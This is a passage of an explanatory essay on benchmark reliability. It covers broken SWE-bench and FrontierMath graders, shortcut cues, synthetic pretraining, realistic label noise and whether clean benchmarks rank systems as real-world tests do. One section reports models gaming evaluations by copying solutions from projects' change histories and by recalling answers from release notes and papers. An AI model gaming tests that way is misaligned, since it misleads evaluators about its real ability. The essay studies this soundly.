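Many of the faults found in these audits caused correct answers to be marked wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a problem for which the grading program was wrong, and five model configurations gained credit when Epoch fixed it. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI classed 35.5% of the audited tasks as having tests that were too narrow. One task required a function named "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other name failed. OpenAI classed another 18.8% as having tests that were too wide. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes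 for two other faults.

Other faults hide failures. If a test checks too little of the requested change, an incomplete fix passes. This was the main fault in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro tasks according to engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. Even thorough tests can miss reasons a project's maintainers would reject the code.

Models appear to have passed some broken tasks, judging by their scores. According to OpenAI, the best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro reached 80.3%, or about 587 of 731 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes were on broken tasks. If 249 were broken, the minimum is 105. Models may have passed these tasks because the tests were weak or because they correctly guessed an unstated requirement.

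A model could also pass a faulty test from memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One task needed a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes. A faulty test of this kind favours models that have seen the solution over models that work only from the description, so the resulting errors are not random and can change a ranking.

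Noise can also hide a model's failure when its answer is marked wrong, if testers blame the answer key, as they did with the old benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned.

How auditors choose items affects which kind of fault they find. Starting from a model's failures is an efficient way to find correct answers that were marked wrong. But a task whose tests were so weak that o3 always passed could never have entered OpenAI's sample of 138. Such an audit will tend to raise scores, even if a full audit would also have removed credit for some answers.

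### Shortcuts that survive a correct key

Even when a benchmark's answer key is perfect, a model can score well by using the wrong method. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, but he was responding to his questioners' unintended body language. His answers were correct, so rechecking the sums would not have revealed this. Pacchiardi and colleagues looked for a similar problem in 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, covering subjects such as law, moral judgement and spatial reasoning.

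They divided each benchmark into three parts. On the first, they trained simple classifiers that used superficial features of the text, such as its words, word pairs and reading difficulty. They used the second to choose the best version and the third to measure how well it predicted the answers.

The benchmarks offered different numbers of choices, so the researchers measured success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

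κ = (accuracy − accuracy expected by chance) / (1 − accuracy expected by chance)

If guessing gives 50% and the classifier scores 80%, κ is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A benchmark without such cues should have a κ near zero. Nine of the 19 benchmarks exceeded 0.2, the usual threshold for detectable agreement. Two of them, the spatial-reasoning test SpaceNLI and a legal test called Corporate Lobbying, exceeded 0.6.

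To test whether language models actually use these cues, the researchers compared 44 models on the questions the classifier had answered correctly and on those it had missed. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the first group, but the evidence was moderate at best (adjusted p-values of 0.06 to 0.09), and those questions might simply be easier. A stronger test would change the telltale words without changing the correct answer, then check whether the models' answers changed.

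Models can take shortcuts by looking things up as well as by exploiting a question's wording. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a model solved a problem no model had solved before, but appeared to have found a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Testers would have to control what models can look up to prevent these shortcuts, since correcting the answer key would not.

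### The objection about ambiguous questions

Critics of cleaning object that it removes questions with missing details or several reasonable interpretations, which are the kind that real users send.

The audits removed a lot of this material. For example, Vendrow and colleagues rejected a question that asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, when the picture gives no way to tell. A good assistant would say so, but the platinum version doesn't test for that answer because the question is gone. Northcutt and colleagues similarly set aside more than half of the faulty ImageNet images when they compared models on corrected labels, because the workers had not agreed on a single replacement label.

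Defenders can reply that ambiguity deserves its own test, with deliberately ambiguous items and a key that specifies a good response to each, such as a clarifying question or a refusal to guess. When an ambiguous item gets into an ordinary test by accident, the key usually accepts only one interpretation, and a model that chooses another reasonable one loses the mark. The score then depends partly on luck and is a poor measure of how the model handles ambiguity.

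The reply is sound in principle, but such tests need the same care as any other. SQuAD2.0, one of the fifteen audited benchmarks, includes questions that its passages cannot answer, to see whether models will decline. Many of these questions are confusing or nonsensical. One is "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", apparently because a worker changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

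Auditors also have to decide which gaps in a task's instructions a competent system should fill. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, OpenAI gave its reviewing agents access to the surrounding code, because the rest of a project often makes an incomplete instruction clear. OpenAI treated a task as underspecified only if the missing requirement could not reasonably be inferred. A stricter rule would have removed tasks that test a useful skill, since programmers often have to work out what a brief request means.

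Separate tests of clear and ambiguous questions don't measure how often ambiguity occurs. Suppose a model answers 99% of clear questions well and 60% of ambiguous ones. It will satisfy about 95% of requests if one in ten is ambiguous, but only about 80% if half are. Testers can learn the proportion of ambiguous requests only from a sample of what users send.

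## Does real-world data contain structure that clean tasks lack?

Nobody can build a realistic rate of ambiguous requests into a clean benchmark without first measuring how often users send them. A defender of clean tests can accept this and still maintain that such facts have little to do with generalisation. The strongest version of this claim is that a learner needs only a few regularities to generalise: known parts combine into new wholes (composition), parts contain smaller parts (hierarchy), patterns return (recurrence), and some changes make no difference, such as moving a cow from one side of a photograph to the other (invariance). A clean task can contain all of these. On this view, the rest of real data is either content, such as the fact that cows give milk, or noise.

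### The theoretical case for a few regularities

Two theoretical papers support the premises of this claim, although neither concludes that clean tasks are enough. In *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017), Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick asked how networks of modest size can recognise pictures. A picture with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can take 256^1,000,000 forms, so no network could store an arbitrary rule assigning an answer to each. They argued that the physical world produces only a tiny, orderly fraction of the conceivable rules, because things mostly influence their neighbours, the same laws hold everywhere, and complicated objects form through a series of simpler steps.

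In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argued that real data sets are much simpler than chance would make them, and that neural networks already favour simple patterns. Simple data have low Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, while a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity. Even a language model with random, untrained parameters was more likely to produce simple sequences.

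Both arguments compare the world with pure chance, but data can be much simpler than random and still contain a great deal of structure. If a program could compress a million-bit data set to 100,000 bits, the data would be extremely simple compared with coin tosses, but 100,000 bits is still far more than a designer could write down as four regularities. Theory does not establish how much of the remaining structure a learner needs.

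### What artificial pretraining recovers

One way to test this is to pretrain a model on artificial data that contain little except the regularities. If the regularities are what matter, the model should then learn natural tasks nearly as well as one pretrained on natural data.

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, measured how close such a model comes. They fine-tuned a small Transformer on six tasks, which included summarising news, answering questions about a passage, translating computer code and working out the ingredients of a chemical reaction. For each kind of pretraining they calculated

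share recovered = (score − score from a random start) / (score after natural pretraining − score from a random start).

A share of 0% means the artificial data did not help, and 100% means they were as good as a long run on web text.

The best existing artificial task, called LIME, consists of substitution puzzles with meaningless symbols. The study also included much simpler tasks. In one, called Set, the model deletes repeated symbols, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". In another, it only copies its input.

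| Pretraining | Average share recovered, six tasks | Summarising news | Answering questions about a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, short run | 77% | 89% | 83% |
| LIME | 67% | 85% | 55% |
| Set | 65% | 82% | 52% |
| Copying | 46% | 67% | 15% |

Surprisingly, training a model to delete repeats recovers nearly two-thirds of the benefit of pretraining on natural text. This is good evidence that much of the benefit doesn't depend on natural content. But the share is lower on tasks that depend more on understanding the text. The Wikipedia run also beat both the Set run, which was at least as long, and the LIME run, which was three times as long. Even on code and chemistry, which are not natural language, it did at least as well as LIME.

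Part of the benefit may come from the scale of the starting parameters rather than from regularities in the data. Wu and colleagues took the model pretrained on Set, kept only the average and spread of each group of parameters, and drew new random values to match. This erased whatever the individual parameters had stored about repeated symbols, but still recovered 39% of the benefit of natural pretraining. Lowering the starting value of one type of parameter recovered 21% without any pretraining. Better scaling could therefore account for more than half of what Set contributed.

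A later experiment gives stronger evidence that the rules themselves help. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial data before training them on natural text. The most effective artificial language they used consists only of brackets. Every opening bracket must have a matching closing bracket, but the pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]", much as grammatical links between words cross in some Swiss German sentences.

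A model with a billion parameters needed 1.63 billion tokens of web text to reach a certain error in predicting the next token. With the bracket warm-up, it reached the same error with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text.

As a control, Hu and colleagues also warmed up the model on random strings. This left it worse at predicting text than no warm-up, so not all early training helps. They then generated strings in which symbols followed one another about as often as in the bracket language, but without the rule that every bracket must have a partner. These strings helped less than the bracket language did. Finally, they identified the components that the model relied on for brackets and found that it still relied on them after learning English.

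The saving is real but limited, since only about 30 million of the 1.10 billion tokens were brackets and the rest were natural text. The warm-up also improved the model's grammar overall but made it worse on some individual points.

The two studies had different results for copying. In Wu and colleagues' study, it recovered 46% of the benefit, but in Hu and colleagues' experiment, a language of repeated strings such as "123123" made the model worse at predicting text. The studies used different models and measures of success, so both results may be right. If they are, no single list of regularities will suit every learner and purpose, and the designer of a clean task has to choose which ones to include.

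*Pre-training without Natural Images* (Kataoka, Okayasu and colleagues, 2021) replaced photographs with fractals, intricate patterns that a computer draws by repeatedly applying a few geometric transformations. Each set of transformations defines a category, so every label is correct and nobody has to assign it. After fine-tuning on photographs, networks first trained on fractals beat those first trained on large photograph collections in some comparisons but not others.

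The number of images seems to matter less than one might expect. *Scaling Backwards* (2024) describes a set of only 1,000 fractal images that prepared networks at least as well as the original million. Variety did matter, however. When Kataoka and colleagues increased the number of fractal categories from 16 to 1,000, accuracy on a collection of small photographs in 100 classes rose by 16 percentage points.

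In all these experiments, the models then trained on the natural task or on natural text, where they could have learned whatever the artificial data lacked. The results therefore cannot show that the artificial data contained everything important.

### The same task in a grid and in a room

Experiments that vary the richness of the training world address that question more directly. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) reports several experiments, including the one with interactive worlds and still images that critics of toy problems cite. Another is more relevant to clean benchmarks because it sets the same instruction task in two worlds.

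The first world was a flat nine-by-nine grid, which the agent saw from above. The second was a simulated three-dimensional room, which it saw from a first-person view. In both, the agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed, which required applying a familiar action to familiar objects for the first time.

| World | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new combinations |
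|---|---|---|
| Grid, seen from above | 99% | 40% |
| Grid, with the view centred on the agent | 93% | 60% |
| Three-dimensional room | 99% | 63% |

A researcher who used only the first grid would conclude that this kind of agent is poor at combining what it knows, but the same design did much better in the room.

For the middle row, Hill and colleagues changed the grid so that the agent saw only the cells around it and always appeared in the centre of its view. This made training harder, but it closed 20 points of the 23-point gap between the grid and the room. The agent-centred view is a form of invariance, since an object two steps to the left looks the same wherever the agent is standing. The grid could contain this regularity, but in its usual form it did not.

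The evidence has limits. Each figure averages only five agents, and on a simpler task, finding objects by colour and shape, the room's lead of 97% to 91% could easily be chance. The room was also a simulation with exact rules and no wrong answers, so it would count as a clean benchmark. The experiment therefore compares two clean worlds, one richer than the other, and Hill and colleagues acknowledge that even the richer one is far simpler than reality.

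A three-dimensional world was also not enough to make agents generalise well. Hill and colleagues taught agents in such a room to obey instructions like "find a not box", which meant going to the other object. After practising negation with six words, agents obeyed it for new words 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between two objects. In the same room and with the same rule, agents reached 60% after practising with 40 words and 78% with 100.

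### SCAN and its three verbs

The effect of vocabulary has changed how researchers interpret SCAN, a well-known clean benchmark that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2017. SCAN asks a model to translate simple commands into actions, so that "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK. It has no wrong labels, no ambiguity and no irrelevant words. In its best-known test, the training data contain "walk", "run" and "look" in many combinations but "jump" only on its own. The model must then translate commands such as "jump twice". Standard networks failed almost completely, and many researchers took this as evidence that such networks cannot combine known parts in new ways.

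Arkil Patel and colleagues re-examined the test in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022). They added more verbs to the training data and used them in combinations, but still showed "jump" only on its own. Standard networks then reached nearly perfect accuracy, probably because a network can fit the data by treating each verb as a special case when it has only three to combine, but a general rule becomes the easier solution when there are many.

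Networks trained on the original data do fail, as reported, but the cause was a training set with too few verbs. Rejecting the whole type of network because of that result would have been wrong. The larger version is just as clean as the original, so the failure was not due to a lack of noise. Before using a small clean task to screen out a method, a tester should check whether the failure persists when the same task has more words, objects or categories.

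### Rare items and items that come in bursts

Real-world data contain structure in how often things occur, apart from any rule about them. In text, a few words are very common and most are rare, a pattern called a long tail. Words are also bursty, meaning that a rare word such as a character's name appears many times in one book and hardly ever elsewhere. Clean tasks often lack both patterns because their designers show every item equally often and in random order.

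In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Stephanie Chan and colleagues tested whether this matters. In-context learning is a model's ability to learn something new from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. They showed Transformers short sequences of handwritten characters, all labelled except the last, and asked for the missing label. A model could answer from memory if it had learned that character's usual label during training, or it could use the label given to the same character earlier in the sequence.

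When the characters were spread evenly, the Transformers memorised the labels and could not use examples of new characters. They learned to use the examples, an ability called in-context learning, when characters came in bursts and many were rare. These models could no longer answer from memory, but a model trained on characters whose frequencies followed a long tail, like that of natural language, could do both. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, did not develop in-context learning from the same data.

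A designer who evened out the frequencies to remove a distraction would therefore have removed the cause of an important ability. The experiment also gives some support to defenders of clean tasks, because Chan and colleagues produced the effect in a small, fully controlled setting. They could add burstiness once they suspected it mattered, but they suspected it because they had looked at natural data.

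### Real label errors are not random

The claim also assumes that whatever is left in real-world data, apart from the regularities and the content, has no structure. Label noise is a good way to check this, because researchers often imitate it by replacing a random share of the correct labels. Three studies trained models on data with either random or realistic label errors, then tested them on correct labels.

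For *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues searched the web for pictures by category name and had three to five people check each of 212,588 results. They used the wrong results to build training sets in which 0% to 80% of the pictures did not match their labels. For comparison, they made sets with the same shares of random labelling errors.

Labelling errors in images from the web follow patterns. In *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels*, Jiang and Yang (2020) give the example of a search for ladybugs that returns flies and other bugs. They also note that people confuse a Honda Civic with a Honda Accord more often when the photograph shows the car from the side than from the front. The chance of an error thus depends on the particular image as well as its category.

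These web errors usually did much less damage than random ones. With 60% of the training data wrong, a network that identified car models was 66% accurate with web errors and 9% with random errors. But on a collection of everyday objects, networks pretrained on photographs reached about the same peak accuracy with both kinds of error.

Remedies were less effective against the web errors. Jiang and colleagues developed a training method that gives more weight to examples whose labels are probably right. For networks trained from scratch on the everyday objects, it raised average accuracy by 12.6 points under random errors but by only 2.1 under web errors. The gain was larger under random errors partly because they had done more damage, leaving more to repair. Another common remedy, stopping training before the network memorises the errors, also seemed likely to help little, because accuracy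 fell much less from its peak under web errors than under random errors as training continued.

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) found something similar for text in *NoisywikiHow*. The task was to match a step from a how-to article, such as "Check calories on food packaging", with its goal, such as "Losing Weight". To imitate human mistakes, they replaced steps with very similar ones that belonged to other goals. They call this real-world noise, although a program inserted it by rule. At the higher error rates, models trained with these errors generalised much better than models trained with the same share of random errors.

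The experiment also suggests why some remedies fail. Several discard or downplay difficult examples, on the assumption that wrongly labelled examples are harder for a model than correctly labelled ones. The two groups differed clearly in difficulty when the errors were random but overlapped when the errors were realistic, so these remedies could not distinguish them and often did worse than ordinary training. One method that corrects labels example by example helped with both kinds of error.

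The third study, *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024), used real human errors. It collected 502,310 product titles from the Polish marketplace Allegro, 15% of which sellers had listed in the wrong category. The right categories came from customer complaints and the company's experts.

| Training labels | Accuracy on correct labels, ordinary training | Best accuracy with any remedy |
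|---|---|---|
| All correct | 74.9% | – |
| 15% random errors | 72.0% | 73.3% |
| 15% errors between categories that a model confuses | 70.8% | 72.0% |
| 15% real errors | 63.7% | 63.7% |

Real errors lowered scores by 11 points, while random errors lowered them by three. The third row shows the researchers' most careful imitation of real errors, which swapped labels between the categories that a trained model was worst at distinguishing and still lowered scores by only four points. Remedies that recovered more than a point under artificial errors recovered essentially nothing under real ones, and three of them lowered scores further.

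Rączkowska and colleagues then tested the models on mislabelled products they had not seen in training. With purely random errors, the models almost never predicted a product's particular wrong label. With real errors, they eventually gave the seller's wrong category for up to 70% of the mislabelled products. They had learned to predict this noise from patterns in sellers' mistakes, such as listing all-season tyres under summer tyres.

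### Why the three studies disagree about harm

All three studies agree that models treat realistic errors differently and that many remedies for random errors fail on them. They disagree about which kind is more harmful:

| Study | Source of the realistic errors | How they enter the data | Harm compared with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Web searches | A wrong picture appears under an existing label | Usually much less |
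| Wu, Ding and colleagues | A rule that imitates people | A wrong step appears under an existing label | Less |
| Rączkowska and colleagues | Sellers | A product receives another category's label | Much more |

The third column may explain part of the disagreement. A fly labelled as a ladybug does little harm if the test contains no flies, and it looks enough like a ladybug for the network to learn something useful from it. Labelling an all-season tyre as a summer tyre confuses two categories that are both in the test, so a model that learns this error will score lower.

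The errors are also spread differently across categories. Jiang and colleagues gave every category the same share of errors. On Allegro, some specialised categories had more than half of their products listed under other categories, and Rączkowska and colleagues suspect that these categories account for much of the damage. Nobody has varied these two factors separately, so both explanations are provisional.

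A researcher who adds 15% random errors to a clean task tests a method against one kind of noise. The result could be too pessimistic for a web search or too optimistic for a marketplace.

### Which versions of the claim survive

The evidence supports a modest version of the claim, that a model can learn something useful for natural data from artificial data with the right rules. The brackets are the clearest case because the controls rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

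Designers could plausibly also build any particular regularity that matters into a clean task. The agent-centred view, the larger vocabulary and the uneven frequencies all worked in controlled settings. But the original grid, the original SCAN and evenly spread data each lacked something that mattered, and nothing in the tasks themselves revealed the omission.

Clean tasks leave out more than content and formless noise. Real label errors have patterns that models learn and that random errors don't reproduce. None of the artificial tasks that Wu and colleagues tried on all six natural tasks matched even a short training run on Wikipedia, which would be odd if natural text added only content that a learner didn't need.

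Even if training on an artificial task gave a model the full benefit of natural pretraining, the task would not be a sufficient test. The training may help the model even if scores on the task don't predict how well it does elsewhere. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the model that learned to copy with over 99% accuracy recovered 46% of the benefit of natural pretraining, while another that never exceeded 77.7% on an artificial bracket task recovered 49%. Hu and colleagues' smaller model became worse at learning English when it was trained on brackets beyond the first 30 million tokens, although the extra training should, if anything, have improved its bracket score.

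## Do clean benchmarks and simulators rank systems as reality does?

A clean benchmark can rank systems correctly even if it predicts their scores on a realistic test badly. Researchers can give the same systems a clean test and a realistic one, then measure concurrence, the agreement between the two rankings.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose four models take a clean test and three different field tests, with these percentage scores:

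| Model | Clean test | Field test 1 | Field test 2 | Field test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 45 | 60 | 90 |
| B | 80 | 40 | 66 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 40 | 15 |
| D | 30 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Pearson's r with the clean test | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Kendall's τ with the clean test | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Pearson's r measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a graph of field scores against clean scores. If x is a model's clean score, y its field score, and x̄ and ȳ the averages, then

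r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Kendall's τ ignores the size of the differences and counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In field test 1, every score halves, and r and τ both equal 1. In field test 2, B overtakes A. Five of the six pairs keep their order, so τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67, but r is still 0.97 even though A, which came first in the clean test, is now second. In field test 3, the order is unchanged but A's lead is out of proportion to its lead in the clean test, which lowers r and leaves τ at 1.

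Some studies report Spearman's ρ, which applies Pearson's formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. For field test 2 it is 0.80.

None of these measures shows how much worse a system chosen by mistake performs in reality. Robotics researchers therefore also use the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) defines. For each system, the tester finds the largest difference in real score between it and any system that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. The tester then averages these differences across all the systems. In field test 2, the difference is six points for A and for B and zero for the others, so the average is three points. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) recommends such measures partly because r can be unstable when the systems have similar real success rates.

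### Twenty approaches to question answering

The fullest study of concurrence is *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The researchers compared 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of which used pretraining. An approach here is a network design together with a way of training it. They trained every approach separately on each of 32 benchmarks, then tested it on that benchmark's own questions.

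Liu and colleagues asked whether a model design that does better on one benchmark also does better on another. This differs from the experiments of Štefánik and colleagues, who trained models on SQuAD and tested them on other data. A model trained only on SQuAD may do badly elsewhere even if its design is the best available for every benchmark.

Six benchmarks with questions written by people mostly ranked systems similarly, with τ ranging from 0.69 (NaturalQuestions and DROP) to 0.94 (SQuAD and QAMR). This agreement is surprising because the benchmarks differ. DROP requires arithmetic, HotpotQA requires combining facts from two passages, and NaturalQuestions consists of real users' searches. Liu and colleagues suggest that nearly all of them also require working out who did what to whom, and that an approach that does this better scores higher across the benchmarks.

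The researchers could also remove much of the training data with little effect on the ranking. When they cut SQuAD's training set from 88,000 questions to 20,000, the new ranking agreed with the original at τ = 0.94. With 1,000 questions, τ fell to 0.77.

Liu and colleagues next tried benchmarks that a program creates by deleting a word or phrase from natural text for the system to fill in. Two such sets from children's books agreed with SQuAD at 0.85 and 0.88, and a set from novels called LAMBADA at 0.85. A set from CNN news articles agreed less well, at 0.82, largely because of two versions of one approach, DocumentReader. Its original software treated every word outside a fixed vocabulary as the same unknown word. This mattered little on SQuAD, but the CNN set replaces people's names with numbered markers, and the software treated these as the same word too. Even after Liu and colleagues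 fixed this, DocumentReader's gains on SQuAD did not carry over to the CNN set.

### Why bAbI fails and another artificial test succeeds

The bAbI tasks are short artificial stories about a toy world. In one, John picks up a football in the playground, Bob goes to the kitchen, and the model has to say where the football is. The rules are exact and the answers are correct, so bAbI is a fully clean benchmark. Its rankings of systems had little in common with those of the human-written benchmarks.

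One reason is that most approaches did perfectly or very badly. With 900 training stories, 18 of the 20 approaches scored 100% on the simplest task, so it cannot rank those 18. On the task that requires two facts, scores ranged from 9% to 100%, but their order was unrelated to the order on SQuAD, with a τ of about zero calculated from the published scores.

The two approaches that failed the simplest task were versions of SpanBERT, which scored 57% and 61%. On SQuAD they scored 86.2% and 88.7%, and the larger one came second of all 20. A developer who used this bAbI task as a screen would have rejected one of the best approaches. The failure seems more likely to come from some mismatch between the model and that small task than from a missing ability, because with 9,000 training stories the smaller SpanBERT scored 99.5% on the harder two-fact task and still only 57% on the simplest one.

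Liu and colleagues then tried to build the simplest artificial benchmark that would agree with SQuAD. Their first attempt, FuzzySyntheticQA, uses passages of 150 random words. To make a question, a program takes the words around the answer, swaps some for related words, shuffles them slightly and drops about a fifth. The model has to find the matching place in the passage, which is a crude version of the word-matching shortcut that often works on real questions.

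The ten approaches without pretraining ranked in nearly the same order as on SQuAD. Pretraining, which had produced the largest gains on SQuAD, did not help, and the larger SpanBERT scored 0.4%. Using passages from Wikipedia instead of random words barely improved agreement with the SQuAD ranking (τ = −0.19), so the lack of natural-looking text was not the cause of the mismatch.

The second attempt, WikidataSyntheticQA, draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each passage is a string of 50 facts, written stiltedly as, for example, a person's name, the word "birthplace" and a town. The question repeats one fact with a part missing. The program varies the names of people, places and relations. It also sometimes reverses a relation, so that "employer" becomes "employee", or replaces a thing with its category, so that NASA becomes "space agency". The benchmark still has no natural sentences,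 but its results agreed with SQuAD's about as well as those of the human-written benchmarks did.

The ranking depends on the varied names, even though they might look like clutter. Without them, every approach scored almost perfectly by matching words, so the scores no longer ranked the approaches. The variation forced the models to use knowledge of related words, which comes from pretraining and also helps in answering real questions.

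The result shows that a clean benchmark can rank approaches as natural ones do, but it is weaker evidence that a new clean benchmark will. Liu and colleagues already knew the ranking they wanted to reproduce, and they built the second test after seeing the first, FuzzySyntheticQA, fail to reproduce it. A designer without a natural benchmark to compare against would not have known that the first test had failed.

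### How a wide range of systems hides disagreement

A single figure for all 20 approaches conceals an important difference between these benchmarks. The published scores make it possible to calculate agreement with SQuAD separately for the two generations of approach:

| Benchmark | τ, all 20 approaches | τ, ten without pretraining | τ, ten with pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsQA (people wrote the questions) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
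| WikidataSyntheticQA | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ReCoRD (missing names in news) | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| FuzzySyntheticQA | −0.27 | 0.78 | −0.24 |

Much of the agreement between ReCoRD and SQuAD (τ = 0.79) comes from comparing approaches with pretraining to approaches without it. These comparisons make up 100 of the 190 pairs, and the pretrained approach wins every one on both benchmarks. Among the ten older approaches, the two benchmarks order only 29 of 45 pairs the same way, when chance would give about 22. A researcher choosing between those ten in 2018 would have learned little from ReCoRD about how they would do on SQuAD.

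Liu and colleagues trace the problem to how ReCoRD's questions were chosen. Its makers discarded every question that a strong model of the time answered correctly, so the older approaches scored only 29% to 39% on the resulting test.

The same effect is even larger for r. For example, ten weak systems and ten strong ones might have group averages 16 points apart on both tests, with a standard deviation of three points within each group. If the order inside each group on one test is unrelated to the order on the other, r is still about 0.88 and τ about 0.53. Both figures are correct, but they reflect only the fact that strong systems beat weak ones on both tests. Someone choosing a system usually wants to compare the leaders, and in this example their order on one test doesn't help predict their order on the other.

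### Tests of composition and of architecture

Benchmarks can also rank systems differently when their designers say they measure the same thing. In 2023, Kaiser Sun, Adina Williams and Dieuwke Hupkes ranked six modelling approaches on 18 tests of composition, the ability to combine known parts in new ways. The best approach often differed from test to test. Rankings on human-written datasets agreed better with each other than with rankings on artificial ones, which did not agree well among themselves. Two tests were more likely to give the same order if they shared a source of data than if they shared a definition of composition.

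Peter Shaw and colleagues found a sharper conflict in 2021. A method designed for SCAN, the benchmark of simple commands such as "jump twice", nearly solved some of its tests but did poorly on questions that people had written in ordinary language. A general pretrained model handled ordinary language well but failed several of SCAN's tests. Scores on SCAN also depend on how many verbs the training data contain, so the conflict may partly reflect the version of the task used. Even so, the clean ranking favoured specialised methods that could not handle the many ways people phrase the same request. Shaw and colleagues responded by combining the two kinds of method. This was a sensible way to use a clean test for diagnosis when its ranking could not be trusted.

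The evidence is more favourable when researchers compare architectures rather than finished methods. In 2024, Michael Poli and colleagues tested architectures on small artificial tasks, such as recalling an item from earlier in a sequence. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Scores on the small tasks correlated with how well the architectures predicted real text at larger scales.

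That supports Allen-Zhu's strategy of comparing designs on synthetic tasks, though the comparison uses error in predicting the next token, the measure he distrusts. Agreement with that measure does not show that the small tasks also predict which architecture reasons best.

### Photographs, bad weather and seismic recordings

Vision research allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask the same question about a computer-generated picture and a photograph. *Task Me Anything* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this for models that take both images and text. Some of the generated pictures show cut-out objects in a grid of four or nine squares, without plausible lighting or shadows. Others show a three-dimensional tabletop scene with plausible lighting and shadows. The remaining questions are about real photographs.

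Across 18 models, scores on photographs correlated at r = 0.85 with scores on the grids and at 0.79 with scores on the tabletops, so the tabletops were no better a guide to photographs despite being more realistic. Scores on the grids and the tabletops correlated with each other at 0.99, so agreement between two clean tests is poor evidence that either agrees with reality.

*Bongard-RWR+* (2025) is a benchmark of visual puzzles in which a model must find the rule that separates two groups of pictures. The paper reports that performance on generated pictures predicts performance on real ones, and that the number of pictures in a puzzle has a comparable effect on both.

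*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on rendered scenes of solar installation and vehicle repair. For three questions, it also compared how 22 models ranked on the renders and on real photographs. The rank correlation (ρ) was 0.79 for naming the visible side of a car, 0.68 for reading a tape measure and 0.63 for judging how badly a panel was damaged. Tape reading was the hardest of the three on both renders and photographs.

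RealityBench adds noise to scenes whose exact state the researchers know. The program puts the focus in the wrong place in 15% of frames, adds hand shake to another 15%, and imitates the grain and colour errors of phone cameras. The researchers did not also rank the models on perfect images, so they can't tell how much this noise contributes to the agreement. The comparison also uses only 63 real photographs of damage, which one of the researchers rated alone.

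### Artificial fog and real fog

For noise, the relevant comparison is between artificial and natural damage to an image. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made this comparison for segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They took models trained on ordinary street photographs and tested them on 15 kinds of artificial damage, including blur, fog and snow, and on photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow, and at night.

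Average accuracy under artificial damage correlated with accuracy in real conditions at r = 0.76. Other ways of measuring performance gave values between 0.69 and 0.86. The matches between particular conditions were much less consistent:

| Artificial condition | Real condition | r |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

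Artificial snow was the best guide, even though it doesn't look much like real snow to people. Artificial frost, made by laying a picture of frost over the photograph, was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was. How realistic an artificial test looks to people is evidently a poor basis for choosing it.

These results are too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to go outdoors to collect such images. An r of 0.76 means that a straight line through the scores accounts for about 58% of the variation between models, and the brightness test would be a poor guide for a developer who cares about driving at night.

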